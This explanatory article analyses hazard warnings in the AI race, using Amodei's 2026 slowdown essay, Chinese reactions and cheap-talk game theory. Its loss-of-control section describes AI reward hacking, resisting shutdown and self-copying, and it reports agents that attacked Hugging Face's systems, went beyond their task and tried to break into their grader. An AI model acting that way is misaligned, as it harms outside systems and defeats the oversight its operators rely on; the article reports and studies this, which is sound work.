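# Hazard warnings used to persuade a rival to slow its AI program

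## What a hazard warning between rivals is

A hazard warning is a statement to a rival that an activity carries a serious danger, usually with a request to stop, slow down or add safeguards. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI developers to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also urged the US government to tighten controls on chip exports to China. Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

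Amodei is the warner in that exchange. The warned rivals include Anthropic's American competitors as well as Chinese developers, since the essay addressed the whole industry. A warner may want to reduce the danger, slow the rival, or both, and the rival usually cannot tell which. The rival must still decide what to do, and it could do itself serious harm either by giving up ground over a danger that does not exist or by ignoring a real one.

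### The race and the price of caution

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the work to surpass them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races for it, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, the United States and China.

Winning the AI race looks valuable because many people expect AI to help build better AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) lay out the reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems already write much of the code in AI engineering. Better systems would speed up the design of their successors, and a modest lead might then quickly become decisive. Some writers conclude that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (a system that matches the best humans at most mental work) could dominate the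 rest. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, which rejects this view, the Trump administration's action plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, one side's guess about the other's intentions is partly driving the race.

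A developer in this contest that tests a model for dangerous abilities, or reworks a training method that has produced misbehaviour, reaches its next model later, and the engineers and computers it assigns to this work are not improving the model in the meantime. A pause is the most extreme delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a milder one, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them pursue the goals their designers intend), and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that even his company's partial slowdown put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

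A developer that spends three months on safety work loses three months to its rival unless the rival does the same. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei accepts a version of this constraint. In a passage quoted by the researcher Zilan Qian, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

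Positional gain is the advantage a competitor gets in the AI race when its hazard warning persuades a rival to slow down, even if the hazard is not real.

### Shared and private hazards

Some AI hazards are private, meaning they fall mainly on the developer and the people who deal with it. If a company sells a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice, the company faces the lawsuits and loses the customers, and a competitor abroad may even gain their business.

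A shared hazard harms the warner as well as the rival whose activity causes it. The dominant example in the AI debate is loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues describe how it could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding a proxy for the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once deployed. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist its operators. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. National borders would do little to contain such a system, or a pathogen engineered with the help of AI, wherever the AI was developed.

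The same three authors name three dangers of an AI race. Two of them, a war between nuclear powers and a loss of control, would harm both competitors. The third, being overtaken, harms only the loser, whose loss of position is the winner's gain. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that Chinese experts likewise think even a "winner" cannot escape AI's safety risks.

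As AI systems improve, a hazard that affects only one or two companies can become a danger to everyone. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, with the same disregard for its instructions, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he has an interest in the outcome.

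How a rival interprets a warning depends partly on whether the warner is also exposed to the hazard. If the hazard threatens only the rival, the warner is helping a company it wants to beat, and the rival may fairly ask why. If the hazard threatens both, the warner has an obvious honest reason to speak, but it also has a self-serving one, because it would gain ground if the rival slowed down.

### Warning, request and threat

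A warning is a claim that an action may lead to harm, such as "Your new training method may produce a system you cannot shut down." The claim can be true or false, and the harm would follow whether or not anyone had mentioned it. A request asks the listener to do something, such as "Hold the training run until outside evaluators have tested the last model." It can be reasonable or unreasonable, but not true or false. A threat announces a harm that the speaker will cause if the listener refuses, such as "Hold the run, or we will cut off your chips."

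One text can combine a warning with a request or a threat. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Because he addressed this request to China's adversary, a reader in Beijing has grounds to take it as closer to a threat. Amodei also warns in the essay that AI systems may slip out of control, and whether that is true does not depend on his request.

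A listener can also accept much of a warning but refuse to slow down. The Free Press Journal reports that at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, opposed a general slowdown. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, a danger close to the one that worries Amodei.

A warning is harder to distinguish from a threat when the speaker has some power over the harm. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war over AI is unlikely for now, but that a state might risk one if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage. If an American official told Beijing that the race could end in strikes on data centres, the statement would be phrased as a warning, but the official's own government might be the one to launch the strikes.

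### Three questions and four cases

People arguing over hazard warnings conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the warner believes in the hazard, whether the hazard is real, and whether the warner gains if the rival slows. The warner's private documents and conduct help show what it believes. Evidence about the hazard comes from tests, incidents and arguments about how AI systems behave. Evidence about the gain includes how close the competitors are and how much money depends on the order in which they finish.

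The Fudan University commentary *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats Anthropic's technical concerns and its commercial considerations as separate matters. It begins by noting that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before it called for a slowdown in June 2026. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake, but it is weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe and no evidence about whether AI systems will soon design their own successors.

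A company can sincerely believe a warning and also gain from it. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thought many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held". He also thought that commercial considerations weighed heavily for companies with few defences against cheaper competitors.

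Experts disagree about the hazard itself. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A poll is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built, but it does not depend on the word of Anthropic or any other single party issuing a warning.

A warning is sincere if the warner believes it, and tactical if the warner issues or exaggerates it to slow the rival, whatever the warner believes about the hazard. Either kind can be true or false, which gives four cases. The examples are invented.

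| | The hazard is real | The hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere warning** | A lab finds that its agents attack outside computers after a certain kind of training. It tells a rival that uses the same method, and the rival's agents have the same fault. | A lab misreads a flawed test and concludes that AI models can now design a deadly virus. It warns its rivals in good faith. Biologists later show that the designs would not work. |
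| **Tactical warning** | A lab that has fallen behind calls a rival's new model uncontrollable, only to delay its release. The lab has no evidence and does not care. The model does have a dangerous flaw. | A lab's tests of a rival's model turn up nothing. It raises an alarm anyway, a week before the rival's launch. |

The rows describe the warner and the columns describe the world. Suppose the rival obtains emails proving that the warner's managers wanted only to spoil the rival's launch. The rival now knows the warning was tactical but has learned nothing about its own model, so if it releases the model because of the emails, it may be releasing one with a dangerous flaw. A warner can also be clearly sincere about a hazard that isn't real, as the lab with the flawed test shows.

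A warner's motive affects how much its word should count. Suppose a rival put the chance of a serious hazard at 20 percent before the warning. If it then learns that the warner would have said the same thing whether or not the hazard was real, the warning carries no information, and the rival should go back to 20 percent. Dropping to zero would treat the warner's bad motive as proof of safety. Chinese institutions have in practice separated the warner's motive from the question of whether the hazard is real. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes an attack by the state-run China Daily on the motives behind Amodei's proposal, and notes that Chinese standards and internet regulators themselves say AI may go beyond human control.

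Real warnings usually mix sincere belief with tactics more than the ones in the table do. A lab may believe there is a 5 percent chance of disaster but say 50 percent to alarm its rival more. A rival that notices the exaggeration still has the 5 percent risk to consider.

### Talk, evidence and cost

The ways a warner can back its claim differ in how much trust they require, and words alone require the most. A lab can declare a rival's method dangerous whether or not it has found a hazard, and a rival that sees only the declaration cannot tell which is the case. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like this that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check.

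A rival can test checkable evidence for itself, for example by having its engineers run the warner's experiment code on their own model. Once they have run it, the warner's motive matters far less. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. In its model, a lab that shares only its most alarming findings can weaken trust in the evidence it does share, and a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. Such checking is difficult with AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often off target, and note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

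A lab that halts its own best training run while asking a rival to halt loses ground if the rival refuses. A lab that thinks the hazard is made up has little reason to accept that loss. Halting is therefore a costly signal, an act that a sincere warner would take more readily than a tactical one because faking it means risking a real loss.

Beyond warning of hazards, Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The company gives up some secrecy by doing this, and the access might produce evidence that others could use, but it does not by itself slow Anthropic down. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), reporters for the Chinese tabloid Global Times accept that there are legitimate safety concerns, but argue that the call for a slowdown does not look genuine while the same companies are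 adding computing power and releasing new models. Altman's statement that slowing had hurt OpenAI competitively would answer this objection if outsiders could see the slowdown, but until they can, it is only an unverified claim.

### Doubting the motive and disliking the messenger

The Global Times argument is an example of incentive-based doubt, in which the doubter discounts a warning according to what the warner stands to gain from it. Such doubt ought to shrink if the gain disappears or the warner takes a real loss. It applies to friends as much as to enemies, so an American company could doubt another American company on the same grounds.

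Dislike of anything an adversary says differs from suspicion of its motives, because changing the adversary's incentives would not reduce the dislike. *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, notes that the Global Times makes the same argument about AI that Beijing makes when foreigners criticise its military spending, which is that China threatens nobody and Washington wants to hold it back. Repeating the argument looks like automatic dislike, but it may be a response to Washington's interest in a weaker China, which is the same on both subjects.

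People can also doubt a warning for reasons unrelated to the warner. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) traces much Chinese scepticism to confidence in strict government control and to a culture that sees AI as part of nature, where Westerners see a destructive force. On this view, if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, impose an internet blackout and round up the people responsible. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it. Both arguments are about the hazard, not the warner's commercial interests.

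One can find out why a rival doubts a warning by keeping the claim fixed and changing who makes it. If the rival would believe the same finding from a scientist with no stake in the race, its doubt came from suspicion of the original speaker's incentives or from hostility towards that speaker. If it would also believe the original speaker once that speaker had nothing to gain, hostility was not the obstacle. The difference matters to a sincere warner because evidence or a visible sacrifice can answer a rival that suspects its motives, but a rival that rejects whatever it says may listen only to somebody else.

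## When a warner gains by exaggerating

Incentive-based doubt about a warning rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The warner knows something about the hazard that the rival does not.
2. The rival would slow down if it believed the warning.
3. The warner gains a lead when the rival slows.
4. The warner gains that lead even when the hazard is small.

If all four are true, a warner that has found little danger still wants its rival to be afraid. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, raised this suspicion about Amodei's September essay. A large enough catastrophe would justify any pause, he wrote, but "its size is asserted by the party seeking the pause". The premises are often only partly true, however, and the warner can then have no incentive to exaggerate, or even an incentive to keep quiet. To isolate the incentive to exaggerate, suppose for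 now that the rival believes whatever the warner tells it.

### What the warner knows

A developer usually knows its own unreleased systems better than anyone else. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a version of the AI race in which two firms' newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. If a hazard appears only in the newest systems, one firm may be the only one to see it for months.

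*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a warning from the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the US government to delay while the team did more calculations, which showed that the disaster was improbable. A foreign government that heard about the danger would have had trouble checking it because the project's work was secret.

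The warner loses this advantage once the evidence is public. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. As Sinha summarises it, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program grading them. Any Chinese laboratory could read the same report as Anthropic. A warner has more room to exaggerate a forecast, such as Amodei's about a stronger swarm, because nobody can check it against a published record.

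A warner may also know less than the rival it warns. For example, a lab that has fallen behind may call the leader's new model uncontrollable even though the leader can examine that model and the lab can't.

### The payoff rule

Let G be the positional gain, k what the slowdown costs the warner, and D the harm the warner avoids if the hazard is real. Compared with a world in which the rival carries on, a slowdown gives the warner:

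- G − k when the hazard is low
- G − k + D when the hazard is high

The warner wants the rival to slow whenever the relevant figure is above zero. With invented values of G = 3 and D = 10, the warner's behaviour depends on k.

| Cost to the warner (k) | Hazard is low | Hazard is high | What the warner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | Always warns |
| 5 | −2 | 8 | Warns only when the hazard is high |
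| 15 | −12 | −2 | Never warns, and hides a real hazard |

When k is 0, the warner gains from the rival's slowdown whatever its own tests have found. When k is 5, a false alarm would leave the warner 2 worse off, so it has no reason to raise one. When k is 15, the slowdown hurts the warner so much that it would rather accept the hazard. A company might be in this position if its own main product used the dangerous method, because a warning to the rival would imply that its own product is dangerous too.

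The warner's interest matches the truth when its cost lies between G and G + D, which here are 3 and 13. The width of this honest range is D, so a warner with more to fear from the hazard would tell the truth over a wider range of costs. If the hazard would harm only the rival, D is zero and the range vanishes. The warner then either always wants the rival to slow or never does, whatever the facts about the hazard. A larger G moves the whole range upwards, so a warner with more to gain must also face a higher cost before it will be honest.

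A warner that would never invent a hazard may still exaggerate a real one. Suppose the warner's tests put the chance of a serious hazard at p. It wants the rival to slow if G − k + pD is above zero, which for k = 5 means any p above 0.2. The rival loses 4 by slowing and avoids the same harm of 10, so it will slow only if it puts p above 0.4. If the tests give 0.3, the slowdown is worth 1 to the warner and −1 to the rival. The rival would keep racing if it believed an honest report of 0.3, but would slow if it believed a report of 0.5. A warner can also gain by understating the danger. With k = 9 it wants a slowdown only if p is above 0.6, so if its tests gave 0.5 it would play down the danger, even though the rival would have preferred to know.

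### Where the lead comes from

The size of G depends on how much a lab gains by arriving early. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives rough estimates for three labs competing for one commercial prize. If all three arrive together, each has a one-third chance of winning. A lab that arrives a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance. These odds depend only on the arrival dates, so the lab gains as much from its rivals' delay when the hazard is imaginary as when it is real. That supports the fourth premise, at least where a head start improves a lab's odds.

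The gain is much smaller if only one rival listens. By the same formula, delaying one of the two rivals by a year raises the warner's chance to about 42 percent. The other rival's chance also rises to about 42 percent, because slowing one competitor helps every other one that ignored the warning.

The lead would vanish if every lab published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case and notes that real releases come late and leave some research private. His figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the actual race. He sets the value of a head start at the level that would make racing labs spend half their computing power on improving their models. If customers switched easily to whichever model was best that month, a year's lead would be worth less than he assumes.

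### What a slowdown costs the warner

The largest part of k is usually the warner's own slowdown. A rival that believes a warning has good reason to reply that the warner should stop too. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

If the warner slows down as much as its rivals, it gives up the lead it would have gained. In the running example, this alone raises k to 3, and any revenue the warner loses by releasing its products later raises k above 3, into the honest range. So a lab that proposes to slow as much as its rivals, and would really do it, has little to gain from a false alarm.

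A leader that expects its rivals to catch up is an exception, because it would gain if the companies' relative positions stayed fixed. Sinha points out that a rule requiring certificates for models above some level of ability would preserve the companies' ranking as of the day it took effect. For the top company, G is the lead it would otherwise have lost.

A lab that slows alone gives up much more and gains little safety. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrives a year after two tied rivals has only about a 17 percent chance of winning the prize. His scenario covers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power every lab spends on improving its models, the same period takes 69 months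 and the chance falls to 6 percent. If one lab adopts that limit by itself, the others cut the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The single lab achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would.

Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. The comparison is still useful for judging motives, because a lab that sincerely feared the hazard would see that most of the safety depended on its competitors and would press them to slow just as hard as a lab that only wanted their market share.

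A warner that asks only for audits gives up little, so k is low, but it also can't expect to improve its position much, which weakens its reason to exaggerate. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model such an accord can lower the risk somewhat, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up, so the race does not slow.

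### Whether a frightened rival slows down

The payoff rule starts from a rival that has slowed. Whether fear would make it slow is the most disputed of the four premises.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe often would not deter a state from deploying. Tan considers two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit, and a failure ruins both. Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and C the harm each state suffers if it is not. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)C − I. The state that waits expects −(1 − π)C, since the other state's system is just as likely to fail and would ruin both. The term −(1 − π)C appears in both and cancels, so deploying is better whenever πV is greater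 than I.

Suppose that V is 10, I is 2, π is 0.5 and C is 20. Deploying gives −7 and waiting gives −10, so each state deploys even though it expects a loss. If a warning convinces both states that C is 100, deploying gives −47 and waiting gives −50, so deploying is still better by 3. Tan therefore expects that even a limited but real AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would barely slow the race unless it led governments to impose liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system or to share out the winner's prize. A competitor's warning is unlikely to slow the race if an actual disaster would not.

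Alarm could even make the states speed up. If each thinks its own system is safer than the other's, letting the other go first looks like the greater danger. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. If C is the harm from failure, the state's extra reason to go first is worth 0.1 × C, which is 2 when C is 20 and 10 when C is 100. A more frightening warning raises the state's estimate of C, and so strengthens its reason to go first.

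This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the other state will deploy whatever happens, so waiting does not make a state safer. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can hold if the harm outweighs the advantage of being first. The second is that the warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a failure would be. A warning that changed beliefs about how likely failure is would change π, which does not cancel. If π fell to 0.1 in the example, the expected prize would be 1 against a cost of 2, and neither state would deploy. A warner therefore has a better chance of stopping a rival by arguing that the system won't work as intended than by describing how bad a failure would be.

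Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about the effects of fear. They model two states, a leader and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from losing control to be greater than that.

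Four situations follow, depending on that cost, the gap between the states and the size of the winner's advantage. Both states race if they think the cost is low, and both pause if they think it is very high. In a third situation, between these two, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. In the fourth, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard sees its chance and races.

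Suppose a laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. For two well-informed enemies in a contest where the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that this laggard will stop only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader will pause, even if the laggard races, once it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.4 times as bad. If both think it would be twice as bad, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

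A leader in that position has a strong motive to exaggerate, although its fear is sincere. It has stopped anyway, so it would lose nothing more if the laggard slowed down, and k is close to zero. If the leader could raise the laggard's estimate from 2 to 4, the laggard would stop too.

Sinha reads Amodei's essay as a case of Subversion, because Amodei assumes that the laggard will keep going and asks for chip controls to hold it back. Sinha objects that in this model the laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. The formulas support this objection. They also show that a wider gap can make the laggard slightly harder to stop, because it has even less to lose by racing. If the gap widens until the laggard has less than a 1 percent chance of winning under a mutual pause, the cost it must perceive before stopping rises from 3.6 to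 about 4.1. But a laggard that far behind would win only about 3 percent of the time if it raced alone, so chip controls would still make its racing less dangerous to the leader.

Roussel and colleagues' preprint has not been peer reviewed. They treat the cost of catastrophe as one objective number and leave differences in belief to later work, although beliefs are what a warner tries to change. They also argue that the cost governments perceive is rising, but they cite polls of Americans, which are weak evidence about opinion in Beijing.

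Other models also leave room for a warning to work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits while they compete and can change speed at any time, but a disaster ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only a slower, safer pace is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels either can last, so a warning the firms believe might help them settle on the slower pace. Their result differs from Tan's because a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a race is at least as safe, and often safer, when states on average think a disaster would be worse.

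Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that restraint by one side makes the other substantially less likely to race. They saw no true race in mid-2025, when governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between labs and countries. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless, which is the situation Tan assumes.

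Experimental evidence gives the second premise little support so far. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 0.9 as when it was 0.6. They were more likely to choose it when they fell behind or when their opponent had already acted unsafely. But the risk was private to each participant, and both levels were high. A rival that went from thinking AI safe to thinking it dangerous might react more strongly.

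### How exaggeration can backfire

An alarm can also hurt the warner whether or not the rival slows. Suppose this damage is 1 in the running example, with k = 0. A false alarm earns the warner 3 if the rival slows, so it is worth raising only if the chance of that is more than one in three. A true alarm earns 13, so the chance need only be more than one in thirteen. The damage therefore discourages false alarms more than true ones.

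The rival may conclude that the technology is worth having. If a company claims that AI could shut down a country's power grid, a general will notice that AI could shut down an enemy's power grid. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard is more likely to stop if it fears losing control, and more likely to race if it thinks the winner gains a larger advantage. Suppose the same laggard as before first thinks that the winner's advantage is 70 percent of the maximum. It will stop if it puts the harm from losing control above about 2.2. A warner then raises its estimate of that harm from 2.5 to 3, but also persuades it that the winner takes everything. The threshold rises to 3.6, so the laggard races when it would otherwise have stopped. Sinha notes that American leaders have themselves been claiming that the winner takes everything, as when Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

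A Cold War boast also led a rival to speed up. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, they had 40, and by 1965 they had built more than 1,000. Khrushchev was boasting of his own strength rather than warning of a shared hazard, but a warner who exaggerates what AI can do also risks making a rival speed up.

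An alarm may also expose the warner's own progress. A lab that describes dangerous behaviour in its newest model tells its competitors that such a model exists, and perhaps how to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut back on safety to get ahead if they are nearly level. Openness makes the race more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is almost certain to decide the outcome.

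The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 is their example of a close race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he reversed that decision after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. The model covers knowledge of capabilities, not hazards, and the authors leave a state's decision to disclose for later research. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A warner that reveals its progress may therefore provoke a close competitor but also make an eventual agreement easier to keep.

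Finally, the warner's own government may believe the warning before the foreign rival does. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Roussel and colleagues present the order as a response to such expert warnings. It applied to American companies but not Chinese ones. A warner in that position incurs part of k and receives no G from its foreign rival.

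Domestic rules can also favour the companies that asked for them. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. If new rules burden smaller domestic competitors most, they add to the warner's G. But Sinha sees a gap in this account of Anthropic's motives, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March 2026, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them.

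## Why an unverifiable warning may tell the rival nothing

A rival can work out the warner's incentives as easily as the warner can. If it sees that the warner would want it to slow down whether or not the hazard was real, it has no reason to believe the warning. A warner that has found a real danger may then be unable to convince the rival.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) describes how economists model cheap talk. A sender who knows something the receiver does not says something, and the receiver then acts. Both care about the action and the facts but not about the words. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs are consistent with how the sender behaves.

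*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a company with one demanding job and one easy job. If high ability would leave her bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, she tells the truth about her ability and the company believes her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and the company learns nothing.

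### A warning the warner would always give

In the running example, slowing lowers the rival's payoff by 4 but spares it a harm of 10 if the hazard is high, so the rival slows only if it thinks the chance of high hazard is above 0.4. Without new information it puts that chance at 0.2, so the expected value of slowing is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, and the rival races.

Now suppose that the warner loses nothing if the rival slows down (k = 0). It then gains from a believed alarm whatever its tests found, so it always says "high". In a hundred such cases, the hazard is high in 20 and low in 80, and the rival hears a warning in all 100. The chance of high hazard after a warning is still 20 in 100. A rival that understands this keeps racing, even in the 20 cases where slowing would have left it 6 better off.

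Economists call this outcome babbling. Sobel explains that if the sender prefers the same action whatever it knows, the receiver will take the same action in equilibrium whatever the message. A longer essay or a more frightening forecast would not help, because a warner that had found nothing could publish the same thing.

Both sides lose when the rival can't rely on the warnings. If it could, it would slow in a fifth of cases and gain 6 each time, an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The warner would gain an average of 0.2 × 13 = 2.6. Before running its tests, the warner would willingly promise to report the results honestly, but if they were reassuring, it would do better to break the promise.

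If k is 5, a warning of "high" becomes credible, because a warner no longer gains from a false alarm and says "high" only when it has found a high hazard.

| | k = 0 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's payoff from a false alarm, if believed | 3 | −2 |
| Warner's payoff from a true alarm, if believed | 13 | 8 |
| Rival's estimate after hearing "high" | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rival's response | Races | Slows |
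| Average value of the warnings to the warner | 0 | 1.6 |
| Average value of the warnings to the rival | 0 | 1.2 |

A warner that would lose something if its rival slowed down ends up better off than one that would not, because the rival heeds its warnings. But the rival must know how much the warner would lose (k). If the rival wrongly thinks k is 0, it will ignore an honest warner.

Babbling remains possible even when k is 5. If the rival ignores every warning, the warner may as well say anything, and the rival is then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when nobody has a reason to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from a word's usual meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

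A warner can also answer that question itself. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, imagine a sender who tells a sceptical listener that he would gain from persuading her only if his claim were true. A warner can truthfully say this if k = 5 but not if k = 0. A lab that wants to be believed should therefore explain what it would lose if its rival slowed down, as well as how bad the hazard is.

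The warner in the model lies whenever lying is to its advantage. Farrell and Rabin note that real people lie less than that and are less skeptical of each other. They cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk secured more of the gains from trade than was theoretically possible. But a government facing a foreign competitor is probably more willing to exaggerate than laboratory subjects are, and more practiced at doubting what it hears.

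### "Serious" or "not serious"

Many warners partly share their rival's interests. They want the rival to be cautious when the danger is real, but somewhat more cautious than the rival would choose to be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a sender with this kind of bias can convey.

Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and that the rival chooses a level of caution on the same scale. The rival wants its caution to match the danger, while the warner wants the rival's caution to be 0.1 higher than the danger. Each side considers a level above its preferred one as bad as a level the same distance below it.

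The warner cannot credibly report an exact number. If the danger is 0.5 and the rival believes what it hears, the warner will say 0.6. If the rival learns to subtract 0.1, the warner will say 0.7. Farrell and Rabin explain why a rougher message can still be credible. If the rival recognises only a few messages, even the smallest exaggeration may overstate the danger by more than the warner wants.

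With a gap of 0.1, an honest warner can say "not serious" for any danger below 0.3 and "serious" for any danger above it. The rival responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A warner that finds a danger of 0.2 wants caution of 0.3. It tells the truth because saying "not serious" gets a response of 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 it would get by saying "serious". The boundary is 0.3 because a warner that finds exactly that danger wants caution of 0.4, halfway between the two responses.

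The scale has no room for a third grade. For the warner to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be 0.4 (four times the gap) wider than the one below it, and three such ranges would be longer than the whole scale.

| Gap between what warner and rival want | Messages the rival can believe | Ranges of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three at most | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Two at most | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
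| 0.25 or more | None that carries information | 0 to 1 |

The alarm is the vaguest message in each row. A warner with a gap of 0.1 that finds a danger of 0.95 can't convince the rival that the danger is worse than 0.35, because a warner that found 0.35 would make the same claim. Sobel and Crawford show that in every equilibrium of their model, messages reveal only ranges, and that talk can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces a flawed proof that such equilibria exist with a correct one.

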